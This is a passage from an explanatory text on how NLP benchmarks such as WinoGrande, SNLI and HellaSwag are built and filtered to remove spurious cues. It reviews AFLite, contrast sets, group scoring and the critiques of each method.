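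Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of its words with its twin. A 20-word sentence could therefore differ from its twin by about six words, compared with one or two in the original schemas, so more words could carry a cue. Questions about people used two people of the same gender, so that the pronoun would not give away the answer, and contrasted their traits, feelings or social roles. Questions about objects contrasted their properties, uses or locations.

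Workers earned $0.40 for each pair they wrote and $0.03 for each sentence they checked. At those rates, 77,000 questions with three checks each would cost about $22,000 before fees. About 68% of the questions passed the checks, and the filtering algorithm that followed often removed one question from a pair and kept the other.

The majority vote of three workers was right on 94% of the test set, so people can answer most of the questions that survived filtering. But Kocijan and colleagues found flawed questions in the filtered data. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the reader has to say who "had terrible nerves recently". In another, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square". Three checkers per question evidently missed some word associations and some questions that state their own answers.

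### Adding mirror images to an existing dataset

Some datasets can be balanced after collection. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this for a test in which each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two warrants, or unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to a claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

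BERT seemed to do very well on this test. Its best score in 20 training runs was 77%, when untrained people averaged about 80% and only one system in an earlier competition had passed 60%. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge of the world, so they looked for words that gave the answer away. They measured the strength of a cue *k*, such as the word "not", in a set of *n* questions:

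- applicability, α = the number of questions in which *k* appears in exactly one of the two warrants
- productivity, π = the share of those questions in which the warrant containing *k* is the right one
- coverage, ξ = α / *n*

A cue is worth using if its productivity is above the chance level, here 50%. Across the whole dataset, "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. A rule that chooses the warrant with "not" and guesses on the remaining questions would have an expected accuracy of

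ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57%

On the test questions alone, productivity was only 52% and coverage 77%, so the rule would score about 51.5%. The word "not" therefore explains almost none of BERT's test score. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including common words like "is" and "do" and phrases like "will not". They also tested BERT on partial inputs, and its best run scored 71% from the warrants alone. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, and they add these gains to the 71% to account for all of BERT's 77% score. That sum is rough because it uses the best of 20 runs. The median run scored 67.5% with the warrants alone and only 57.4% with the reason added.

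The mirrored dataset gives better evidence because its cues are balanced. For each question, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the other warrant as the right answer. In one copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is right once and wrong once, so every cue in the warrants, alone or combined with the reason, has a productivity of exactly 50%.

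Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original questions and tested it on the mirrored set. Its best run scored 53% and its median was 50.5%. The runs varied by only about a point around 50%, which is what a model would score if it chose the same warrant whether the claim was asserted or denied. They conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is a fair description of a model trained on 1,210 questions full of cues, but the experiment can't show what BERT would learn from better data.

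They report in a footnote that BERT did beat chance when its training data was also mirrored, and they attribute this to cues that link the claim to the warrant. The Google question shows how such a cue could work. The original claim and its correct warrant both contain "not", while the mirrored claim and its correct warrant both lack it. A model that matches "not" with "not" gets both versions right, just as a model that matches pleasant words gets both monkey questions right.

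### How often an edit should change the answer

Mirroring reverses every answer, but people who edit questions by hand may reverse only some of them. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues work out when the edited questions will be free of single-word cues. Take a word that the editor leaves in place. If it goes with "yes" in a share *p* of the original questions, and an edit reverses the answer with probability *s*, then its share among the edited questions is

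*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

This equals one half if the word was already balanced or if *s* is one half. If every edit reverses the answer, a word that appeared with "yes" 60% of the time appears with it 40% of the time in the edited questions. The two imbalances cancel only when the dataset keeps the original questions alongside the edited ones, as it does with twins and mirrored copies.

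Gardner and colleagues' full derivation assumes that edits to different words are independent of each other and of the answers. They admit that human editors can't meet this condition, and offer the result as a guideline. The result fits the two datasets they checked. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, edits reversed the answer about 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the words in the edited questions looked balanced. In a set of IMDb film reviews, every edit reversed the verdict, and the edited reviews had about as many word cues as the originals.

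### Contrast sets

Those edited questions came from an earlier project that did not try to balance the data. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the creators of a dataset edit some of its test questions by hand, usually so that the right answer changes. A contrast set is the small group of edited questions around one original. The edits should be small, so that any cues in the original stay in place while the answer changes. In one example, a colonel "followed a normal progression once she was picked" as an astronaut, and the edit replaces "once" with "before", reversing the order of events.

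Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to look at a model's answers while writing, since that would fit the set to one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a person could write roughly 1,000 in about a week. They summarize the results with consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and all its edited versions right.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" (2020) introduced contrast sets for ten datasets and tested models that were at or near the state of the art that year. On DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency, the share of sets in which it got every question right, was 39%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with 77.8% consistency. One of the lowest consistency scores, 17.3%, came from a grammar test. In "They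 demanded talks with great urgency", the last phrase describes the demanding, but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" it describes the talks. The model seems to have attached "with" to whichever earlier word it usually goes with, almost regardless of what followed.

The edited questions might be harder than the originals. To check, team members who had not written the questions answered at least 100 original and 100 edited ones from each of four datasets. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited questions, while the models' scores on the same four datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. The largest human drop was on Quoref, a reading test, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's 15.1-point drop there.

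Contrast sets can show that a model is using the wrong rule, but a model that passes them may still be relying on a spurious cue. Editors can write only a few of the possible variations on a question, and the cue may survive in all of them.

### Scoring both twins together

Levesque and colleagues planned to use one sentence from each pair. Later researchers usually tested models on both and gave credit for each separately, which means that a model can earn half marks on a pair while ignoring the word that distinguishes the twins. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, propose scoring each group of related questions by its worst result:

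group score(*x*ᵢ) = minⱼ *f*(*x*ᵢⱼ)

Here *f* is the ordinary score for one question and *x*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th question in group *i*. For twin sentences, a model gets the point only if both answers are right. Random guessing therefore scores 25% instead of 50%, because two independent guesses are both right with probability 0.5 × 0.5. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, scores 50% on single sentences but 0% on pairs.

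A model's accuracy on single sentences, *A*, and its group score, *G*, together show how it fails. It gets exactly one twin right in a fraction 2(*A* − *G*) of the pairs and neither right in 1 − 2*A* + *G*. With two options, a model that gets exactly one twin right has given the same answer to both.

Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande and tested it on the original Winograd schemas, the same schemas without the 37 associative ones, and WinoGrande's development set, a held-out set whose answers are public. They used only sentences that still had a twin. The table also gives the results of two partial-input tests. One deletes both options from the sentence ("doesn't fit into because it is too large"), and the other keeps only the part containing the pronoun ("because it is too large").

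| Test set | Whole sentence: single / pairs | Options deleted: single / pairs | Pronoun's part only: single / pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 89.71% / 79.41% | 60.72% / 40.35% | 64.88% / 33.88% |
| Winograd, non-associative | 89.45% / 79.09% | 58.06% / 34.41% | 59.90% / 25.00% |
| WinoGrande | 71.49% / 58.45% | 53.07% / 31.05% | 53.11% / 22.34% |

The two whole-sentence scores imply that RoBERTa gave the same answer to both twins in about 21% of the 136 Winograd pairs and never got both wrong. On the 284 WinoGrande pairs, it gave the same answer to both in 26% and got both wrong in about 15%. In that 15%, the changed word affected its answer, but in the wrong direction.

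RoBERTa's accuracy on the full development set of 1,267 questions was 78.3%, nearly seven points higher than on the paired ones, which implies that it scored about 84% on the 699 questions without a twin. Elazar and colleagues suspect that these questions are easier and may contain more cues. WinoGrande's usual score therefore depends partly on questions that have no twin to counter such cues.

The partial-input results suggest that the original Winograd schemas contain more cues than WinoGrande does. With the options deleted, RoBERTa got both twins right in 40.35% of the Winograd pairs, about four standard deviations above the 25% expected by chance. On WinoGrande it got both right in 31.05% of pairs, a little over two standard deviations above chance, and a model that saw only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun did no better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues think WinoGrande's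 filtering algorithm is the likely reason for the difference.

These tests may pick up memorized examples as well as cues in the wording. RoBERTa answered both twins of the trophy question correctly from either partial input, although neither "large" nor "small" favours a trophy over a suitcase. Elazar and colleagues found the sentence on three websites, at least two of which were in a web archive that reportedly supplied part of RoBERTa's training text. They suspect that the model had memorized this famous example, which would be contamination.

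### Testing models before fine-tuning

Elazar and colleagues also tested how much common sense the models had before fine-tuning. Their zero-shot test, which involves no training on the task, replaces the pronoun with the right answer and leaves a blank for the changed word, as in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___". The model then chooses between "large" and "small". The test doesn't blank out "trophy" and "suitcase" themselves because models break text into word pieces. If "suitcase" takes two pieces and "trophy" one, the number of blanks hints at the answer.

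None of the six models reached 25% on WinoGrande pairs. The best, the largest ALBERT, scored 58.68% on single sentences and 20.83% on pairs, and the large RoBERTa scored 54.86% and 12.50%. The rewording of the task did not cause the low scores, since RoBERTa did better on the reworded format than on the ordinary one when fine-tuned on each. RoBERTa got exactly one twin right in about 85% of the pairs, when coin flips would do so in half of them. This is a more specific pattern than the random performance Elazar and colleagues describe. In this format, getting exactly one twin right means choosing the same word, perhaps the more common one, for both the trophy and the suitcase.

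On the original schemas, the two strongest models scored well above chance. ALBERT got 57.61% of the pairs right and RoBERTa 47.83%, and removing the associative schemas lowered these scores only to 54.79% and 42.47%. Elazar and colleagues reasonably put more weight on WinoGrande because it has fewer cues, but its sentences are also less natural, which they acknowledge might affect a model that has never seen the format.

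They then fine-tuned the models on increasing amounts of data. ALBERT's group score on WinoGrande rose from 17% with no training to 53% after 2,000 questions, but only to 64% after 16,000. RoBERTa was still at 19% after 4,000 questions. They argue that common sense can't be taught this way because there are too many facts. A model might learn from one WinoGrande question that steel is harder than wood, but it would learn nothing about styrofoam. They conclude that WinoGrande is useful for testing models and shouldn't be used to train them. They also leave open the possibility that ALBERT improved early because it already had some of the knowledge and needed a few examples to learn how to apply it.

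These 2021 findings are about models that people normally fine-tuned. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the analysis doesn't cover the later successes of models without fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 77.7% on WinoGrande without fine-tuning. If every question in that test had a twin, that single-sentence score would require a group score of at least 55%, because the lowest group score possible at accuracy *A* is 2*A* − 1. So the near-chance results for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT don't show that pre-training in general fails to provide this kind of knowledge.

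### How far balancing should go

Twin sentences balance single words but not combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this is a problem for any attempt to remove every cue. Their example is a training set of four film reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled favourable and "very bad" and "not good" unfavourable. Each of the four words appears once with each verdict, so the words are balanced. But a model can memorize the four phrases without learning what "not" does. It will then misjudge "not very good", which contains "very good", and can only guess at "good" alone.

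Balancing the phrases too would fix this but leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs would mean adding a copy of each example with the opposite output, after which the inputs would no longer predict it. In the same way, a dataset that balances every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, contains no information about the answers. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the cues and keeps enough to learn from.

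Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing datasets is desirable, because it can keep models from learning the default assumptions people rely on when they lack information. For example, people assume that a person who receives a gift is happy, or that a statue that doesn't fit into a suitcase is too large. These assumptions are sometimes false, but a model without them would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on richer contexts, including negation and sarcasm, and let them decline to answer when a text is ambiguous. When they gave a fine-tuned RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't say whether the surprise was pleasant, the model classified it as favourable with 99.99% confidence. They think models should not use social stereotypes as defaults, and they accept that balancing removes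 some cues and can help models generalize.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a cue. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a word predicts the verdict from whether changing the word changes the verdict. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a favourable review. Changing "pizza" to "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the verdict, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. In his small model of such sentences, for neither the adjective nor the negation to predict the verdict on its own, exactly half the sentences with each verdict must contain a negation. Real text almost never meets such a condition, and even when it holds, the verdict still depends on both words.

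Eisenstein concludes that benchmark builders should focus on words that predict the answer but could be changed without altering it, and that identifying those words takes knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction and adds that in language tasks, predictive words more often do affect the answer. By this standard, the changed word in a twin pair should affect the answer. The lions question is unsound because "predators" alone identifies the lions.

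The contrast-set paper appeared two years before Schwartz and Stanovsky's critique but avoids much of their objection, which is mostly about training sets. Gardner and colleagues edit only test questions, and they say that removing every systematic gap from a dataset is probably impossible. A model can still learn from its training data that gifts make people happy, and the contrast set checks whether it gives up that assumption when the text contradicts it. Schwartz and Stanovsky also recommend building larger test sets.

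Their defence of default assumptions is weaker for twin sentences. A default is useful when the text leaves something out, but each twin contains the word that determines its answer. A model that outputs "the trophy" for both sentences has not used the word "small", so group scoring rightly gives it no credit for the pair.

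## Removing predictable questions with an adversarial filter

Adversarial filtering uses a model to search for cues like the one in the monkey question, which writing questions in pairs and counting words don't address. The benchmark builder trains a model on some of the questions, checks which of the others it can answer correctly, and removes or replaces those. Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote such a filter, AFLite (short for "lightweight adversarial filtering"), for WinoGrande.

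### How AFLite works

Sakaguchi and colleagues set aside 6,000 of the 53,000 questions that had passed the workers' checks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5,000 of these, used the other 1,000 to monitor the training, and then discarded all 6,000. They used the fine-tuned model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding. Because the model had trained on questions from the same writers, the embeddings could reflect the writers' habits as well as the meaning of each question.

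AFLite then works in rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose 10,000 of the remaining questions at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. The classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the first or second option depending on the total.
2. Use the classifier to predict the answers to all the questions it did not train on.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are 64 classifiers, each with its own random 10,000 questions.
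4. Give each question a score, which is the share of its predictions that were right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, leaving in any that scored below 0.75.

The process ends when a round removes fewer than 500 questions, or when no more than 10,000 are left.

In the first round, each classifier trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 questions and predicts the other 37,000. The expected number of predictions for any one question is therefore

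64 × 37,000 / 47,000 ≈ 50

If a question has 50 predictions, at least 38 must be correct for its score to reach 0.75. A question with 41 correct predictions scores 0.82, so AFLite removes it if it is also among the 500 highest-scoring questions. A question with 37 correct predictions scores 0.74 and stays at least until the next round, when new classifiers train on the remaining questions.

The threshold becomes easier to reach by luck as the dataset shrinks. When about 12,300 questions remain, each classifier has only about 2,300 left to predict, so a question gets about 12 predictions, and nine correct ones are enough to reach the threshold. If the classifiers guessed independently, this would happen about 7% of the time, compared with about once in 6,500 in the first round. Luck is even more likely to produce a high score in practice, because in the late rounds any two classifiers share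 most of their training questions and tend to make the same predictions. The last rounds therefore probably removed some questions that contained no cue.

AFLite removed about 35,000 questions in about 70 rounds, training about 4,500 classifiers. This is practical because the embeddings never change and a linear classifier trains quickly. An earlier method, described below with HellaSwag, retrains its whole model in every round.

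### What the filter found in WinoGrande

AFLite left 12,282 questions, which Sakaguchi and colleagues split into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. To measure the effect, they compared the embeddings of questions whose right answer is the first option with those whose right answer is the second. They reduced each embedding to a single number, its position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and drew a histogram for each group. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms:

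KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*b*) log[*p*(*b*) / *q*(*b*)], summed over the bins *b*

Here *p*(*b*) and *q*(*b*) are the shares of the two groups that fall in bin *b*. The divergence is zero when the histograms are identical and increases as they become less similar.

The divergence was 2.53 before filtering and 0.12 afterwards. Removing questions at random left it at 2.51, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the fall. Sakaguchi and colleagues also tried a filter based on word statistics, which added up how strongly each word in a sentence is associated with the first option and kept only the twins whose totals were close. That lowered the divergence only to 2.42, so single words accounted for very little of the separation.

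The fall to 0.12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured it in the same embeddings that AFLite used to choose what to remove. It shows that the filter worked for this version of RoBERTa, but a different model might still separate the two groups.

The questions the filter removed include the monkey twins and a pair about two climbers. William can manage only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, "because he was very weak" in one twin and "very strong" in the other. Here too, the last word matches the right option in tone. The filter kept the question about Robert and Samuel getting ready for school. It also kept one in which a child screams after a baby bottle and a toy fall, and "it" stops his crying. "It" is the bottle if the child was hungry and the toy if he was full. Neither object has a positive or negative tone, so matching tones doesn't help.

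The climbing example shows how hard it is to decide what the filter should remove. A model can answer by matching "weak" with the person who does worse, but a person would also use the fact that weak climbers stick to easy walls, which is the kind of common sense WinoGrande is meant to test. The case for removing the question is that the same pattern appears in thousands of others, so a model that has learned it can answer without knowing anything about climbing.

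### How models scored

On the filtered test set in 2019, a method based on web searches scored 49.6% and a group of older language models scored 50.9%, both at chance level. BERT scored 64.9%, RoBERTa 79.1% and humans 94.0%.

WinoGrande's questions were also much harder for RoBERTa than older ones. When Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the student-written collection that contains the lions and zebras, it scored 83.1% on the original Winograd schemas but only 58.9% on WinoGrande. When they fine-tuned it on WinoGrande instead, its score on the original schemas rose to 90.1%. They warned that this gain might come from cues the datasets share, and left it to later research to measure how much of the gain those cues explain.

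RoBERTa's score depended heavily on how many questions it had trained on.

| Training questions | RoBERTa's test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% |
| 640 | 58.6% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% |

Sakaguchi and colleagues extended this curve and estimated that models at the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. Better models closed most of the gap sooner. Kocijan and colleagues report that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2%, and say that the filter had delayed human-level scores "only briefly" and that there had been little progress in commonsense reasoning. *WinoWhat* (2025) gives GPT-4's score as 87.5% with a few solved examples in its prompt, and notes that many researchers report scores on the development set because the answers to the test set aren't public.

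### Training on the filtered questions alone

AFLite had rejected most of the questions in the table's largest training set. Sakaguchi and colleagues released 31,690 of the rejected questions as extra training data and added them to the 9,248 that survived. They report in a footnote that BERT and RoBERTa both scored at chance level when trained on the 9,248 alone.

The number of questions can't explain this, because RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the combined set and 67.6% after training on 2,558. If the researchers drew the 10,234 at random, the filter had removed about 7,900 of them. Nearly everything RoBERTa learned about WinoGrande seems to have come from questions that were predictable from its own embeddings.

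One explanation is that training on the removed questions taught RoBERTa cues that AFLite failed to remove from the test set. The filter can detect only what a linear classifier finds in the embeddings of a model trained on 5,000 questions. A model with all its parameters trained on 40,938 questions may learn more complicated patterns. RoBERTa's higher score on development questions without a twin is consistent with this explanation, since Elazar and colleagues also suspect that those questions contain more cues.

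The removed questions may also have taught something legitimate, such as how the task works or how to apply knowledge from pre-training. If RoBERTa had learned only to match favourable words with favoured options, it should have done badly on the test set, because the filter had removed the questions where that rule works, but it scored 79.1%. GPT-4's score also suggests that a model can answer most of the remaining questions without learning the writers' habits, although contamination could have raised that score.

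The filter's design also explains part of the result. AFLite removes questions until classifiers trained on some of the remaining ones can no longer predict the answers to many of the others. When the training and test questions both come from this filtered set, there may be little RoBERTa can learn from the training questions that helps it on the test questions.

A score on WinoGrande therefore depends on which training set the researchers used. The 79.1% is the accuracy of a model trained on unfiltered questions and tested on filtered ones.

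### The reasoning behind the filter

The WinoGrande paper describes AFLite in about a page. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory and tests the method on other datasets. It defines a dataset's bias as the expected accuracy on unseen questions of a classifier given only the embeddings. The goal is to find the least biased subset of at least a given size. An exact search is impractical because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of questions.

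Their solution is to rewrite the bias as a sum over questions. For a set *S* of questions,

bias(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ *p*(*i*), summed over the questions *i* in *S*

where *p*(*i*) is the probability that a classifier trained on a random part of *S* without question *i* answers *i* correctly. AFLite's score for a question is an estimate of *p*(*i*), so removing the highest scores lowers the average. This is a shortcut in the computing sense, since AFLite does not check how removing one question changes the scores of the rest. It recalculates them in the next round instead.

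Le Bras and colleagues first tested the filter, AFLite, on artificial points arranged in concentric rings, with the ring as the label. They gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the label. A linear classifier can't separate rings, but with the extra features it scored 83.5% on the easiest version. After filtering, it scored 50.7%, while a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had removed most of the points with the cue without being given a description of it, and the real task was still solvable.

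That success depends on the test's assumption that the cue is simple enough for a linear classifier and the intended rule is not. This may not hold for language models. If a model understands a question well, its embedding may already contain the right answer in a form that a linear classifier can read, and AFLite would then remove the question because the model understood it.

The results on SNLI, the natural language inference dataset, are similarly mixed. Le Bras and colleagues used RoBERTa embeddings to cut its 550,000 training pairs to 182,000, then trained a new RoBERTa on the remaining pairs. They tested it on HANS, a set of pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The model's accuracy on the three types of pair in HANS was 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. Training on 182,000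 randomly chosen pairs gave lower scores than training on the full set for all three types. Filtering had evidently made the model rely less on overlapping words. On two other collections of tests, though, the filtered and full training sets gave results within three points of each other.

A stricter filter left 92,000 training pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original dataset to 62.6% on the filtered version. Randomly cutting the dataset to the same size lowered accuracy only to 88.3%. With the first sentence of each pair removed, RoBERTa still scored 48.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. The filter left far more "neutral" pairs than "contradiction" pairs, so favouring the most common answer could explain part of that difference.

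Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be discarding questions that are simply easy, and their examples support this. One removed pair has the premise that a little girl with a hat is sitting in the sand and the hypothesis that the girl is wearing a hat. The question is sound, and any model that understands English should get it right. One pair that stayed has the premise that an older gentleman is speaking at a podium and the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech. It is labeled "neutral", though many readers would say that the hypothesis follows.

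### Objections to filtering

A filter based on one model may penalize that model more than others. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite on embeddings from 18 models. They used two natural language inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and two commonsense datasets, Cosmos QA and Social IQa. They changed the procedure to keep the evaluation questions out of the classifiers' training data.

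Stronger filter models produced test sets that were harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the original MNLI questions, but none scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest filter. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. When a model was tested on questions filtered with its own embeddings, its rank usually dropped several places and never improved.

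Phang and colleagues suggest that some of the instability could arise simply because the filtered tests are harder. Models guess on more questions, and when they all score between 35% and 45%, a few answers either way can change their order. On the two commonsense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones. But the tests' difficulty doesn't explain why models fared especially badly on tests filtered with their own embeddings.

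WinoGrande's filter used RoBERTa, which still beat BERT by 14 points. This doesn't rule out that the filter unfairly penalized RoBERTa, because BERT is a weaker model and the penalty could be smaller than the gap between them. Phang and colleagues did not test WinoGrande, but they advise evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the performance of the model that filtered it.

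Five annotators had labelled each evaluation pair in SNLI and MNLI, and Phang and colleagues found that the annotators agreed less on the pairs that survived filtering. Stronger filter models left pairs with even lower agreement. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A mislabelled pair is likely to survive because a classifier that predicts the sensible answer is marked wrong.

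This is less of a worry for WinoGrande as a whole, because people did well on the filtered test set. But Kocijan and colleagues found many filtered questions that break the rules for Winograd schemas. Besides the doctor and tablecloth questions, they cite one they found hard to understand, in which George wants a duel fought with knives instead of guns because the blank "could partially injure them". AFLite can't detect bad writing, and because it looks for patterns shared by many questions, it can miss a word association confined to one, such as "anxiety" with "nerves".

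The filter also broke up many twins, because it scores each sentence separately. A classifier that gives both twins the same answer is right about one of them, and the filter may then remove that one. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The development set supports the higher figure, as 699 of its 1,267 questions (55%) are unpaired. Group scoring therefore has to leave out more than half of WinoGrande's filtered questions. Scoring and removing twins together would have avoided this, but the filter would have removed more questions or kept more predictable ones.

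Schwartz and Stanovsky regard filtering as another form of balancing, with the same limits. A benchmark builder can instead keep the predictable questions and label them, as Yu and colleagues did with ReClor's EASY set. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) sorts questions more finely by recording how a model behaves on each one during training. It plots the model's average confidence in the right answer against how much that confidence varies. Most questions are easy, with high and steady confidence. Some are ambiguous, with confidence that varies a lot, and others are hard to learn, meaning the model seldom gets them right. In WinoGrande's training set, most of the hard-to-learn questions could be difficult for people too. A score for each group would show whether a model's gains come from the easy questions, without anyone deciding in advance which ones are unsound.

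### Replacing wrong options in HellaSwag

AFLite adapts an earlier method that keeps the question and changes its wrong options. *SWAG* (2018) introduced it for a test in which a model reads a video caption and chooses the next one from four options. One option is the real caption, and a language model wrote the other three. In each round, an ensemble of four simple classifiers learned to tell real captions from generated ones by style, such as length and common words. The filter then replaced the generated captions that the classifiers easily identified.

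People scored 88% on SWAG. The best model at first scored under 60%, but BERT soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why. BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, without the caption. When they kept the caption but scrambled the words in each ending, its score fell by less than 10 points. BERT had mostly learned to recognize machine-written text. Using BERT as the filter didn't solve the problem, because the generated endings in SWAG were so poor that BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. With endings from OpenAI's original GPT, its accuracy dropped below 30%.

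HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. Its contexts came from video captions and WikiHow articles. In each round, Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on 80% of the questions, tested it on the rest, and replaced the wrong endings it had easily identified. Workers then judged six endings for each context, and the researchers replaced generated endings that seemed realistic. People scored 95.6% on the resulting 70,000 questions and BERT-Large scored 47.3%, against a chance level of 25%.

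BERT-Large outscored every other model that Zellers and colleagues tested, even though it had been the filter. GPT came next with 41.7%. This is some evidence against the charge that the filtering was unfair to BERT-Large, though most of the other models were much weaker. The choice of filter did affect scores. When they used the smaller BERT as the filter on the WikiHow questions, before any human checks, BERT-Large scored 63%.

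The HellaSwag paper estimated that without better algorithms, reaching human-level accuracy on the benchmark would take about a billion hours of pre-training on a single graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years. It also predicted that the benchmark would need replacing as models improved. By 2025 HellaSwag was a standard test for new models, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored about 92%.

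Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined what such scores mean by having Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the validation set. They compared a sample of its judgements with those of people. The model flagged utterly implausible wording in the wrong options of 85.1% of questions, such as an option recommending car seats in "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". It flagged grammatical errors or typos in the wrong options of 68.6% of questions, but in the right option of only 24.1%.

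When models saw only the endings, without the context, 68% of their predictions stayed the same on average. In one comparison, all ten models answered the same 18% of questions correctly in this setting. Gemma 3 12B scored 79.2% on the full questions and 64.6% on the endings alone, keeping 73% of its margin above chance. The 68% includes wrong answers that stayed the same, but Gemma's scores show that the endings alone often give away the answer.

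Chizhov and colleagues think contamination isn't the main cause. Many of the unchanged answers were wrong, which memorized answers would not be, and questions with close matches in the training data were no more likely to keep the same answer. They can't rule out contamination for models whose training data is secret. They accept that HellaSwag scores are still a rough guide to a model's general ability.

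In the same test on WinoGrande, Gemma 3 scored 49.8% without the sentence, which is chance level. This is unsurprising because the options are only two names or objects, and it doesn't show that AFLite works. It does support Sakaguchi and colleagues' argument for their method, that only removing questions adds no machine-written text and so can't introduce a difference between human and machine style for later models to detect.

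### Keeping only the questions that models get wrong

Some recent benchmarks use a cruder filter that drops every question a chosen model answers correctly. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test with images, started with 68,214 questions, ran four models over them in turn, and kept only the 3,466 (5%) that all four got wrong. Unlike AFLite, this procedure does not look for patterns across questions. It removes a question whether the model used a cue, knew the answer or guessed correctly.

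Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that such a filter can delete whole skills from a test because the filter model has already mastered them. A new model can also beat the filter model by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the questions that would reveal its new mistakes are no longer in the test. Bowman and Dahl would rather have benchmark builders check the labels more thoroughly and make test sets harder or larger.

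Using different models for filtering and testing reduces the direct penalty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps only factual questions that five openly available models all answered wrongly, then evaluates commercial models that had no part in the selection. This doesn't bring back questions that test skills the five models already had, and models from different companies may still make similar mistakes.

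Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong official answers. Suppose 2% of a pool of four-option questions are mislabelled in this way, and four strong models each get 90% of the sound questions right. If their mistakes were independent, all four would fail only one sound question in 10,000, but they would all give the true answer to about 66% of the mislabelled questions and be marked wrong. Nearly all the remaining questions would then be mislabelled. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the true proportion would be lower, but still well above 2%. *KMMMU* relies on official answer keys and human checks to limit this. *DatBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that read images, uses another model to check any question that every tested model fails for wrong labels, ambiguity and unreadable images. The builders discard whatever it flags,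 accepting that they may lose some valid hard questions.

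## Making the premises sufficient and necessary for the answer

A filter removes questions that are predictable to a model, but it doesn't check whether the answers to the remaining questions are sound. The answer to a logic question must follow from the stated premises without any other knowledge, a property called premise-only derivability. It must also be impossible to work out without the premises, because otherwise a right answer doesn't show that the model used them.

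Premises can be sufficient for the answer without being necessary, and vice versa. Suppose a passage states that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, and the question is whether Paris is in Europe. The answer follows from the premises, but almost any model could give it without them. Benchmark builders therefore need to check sufficiency and necessity separately.

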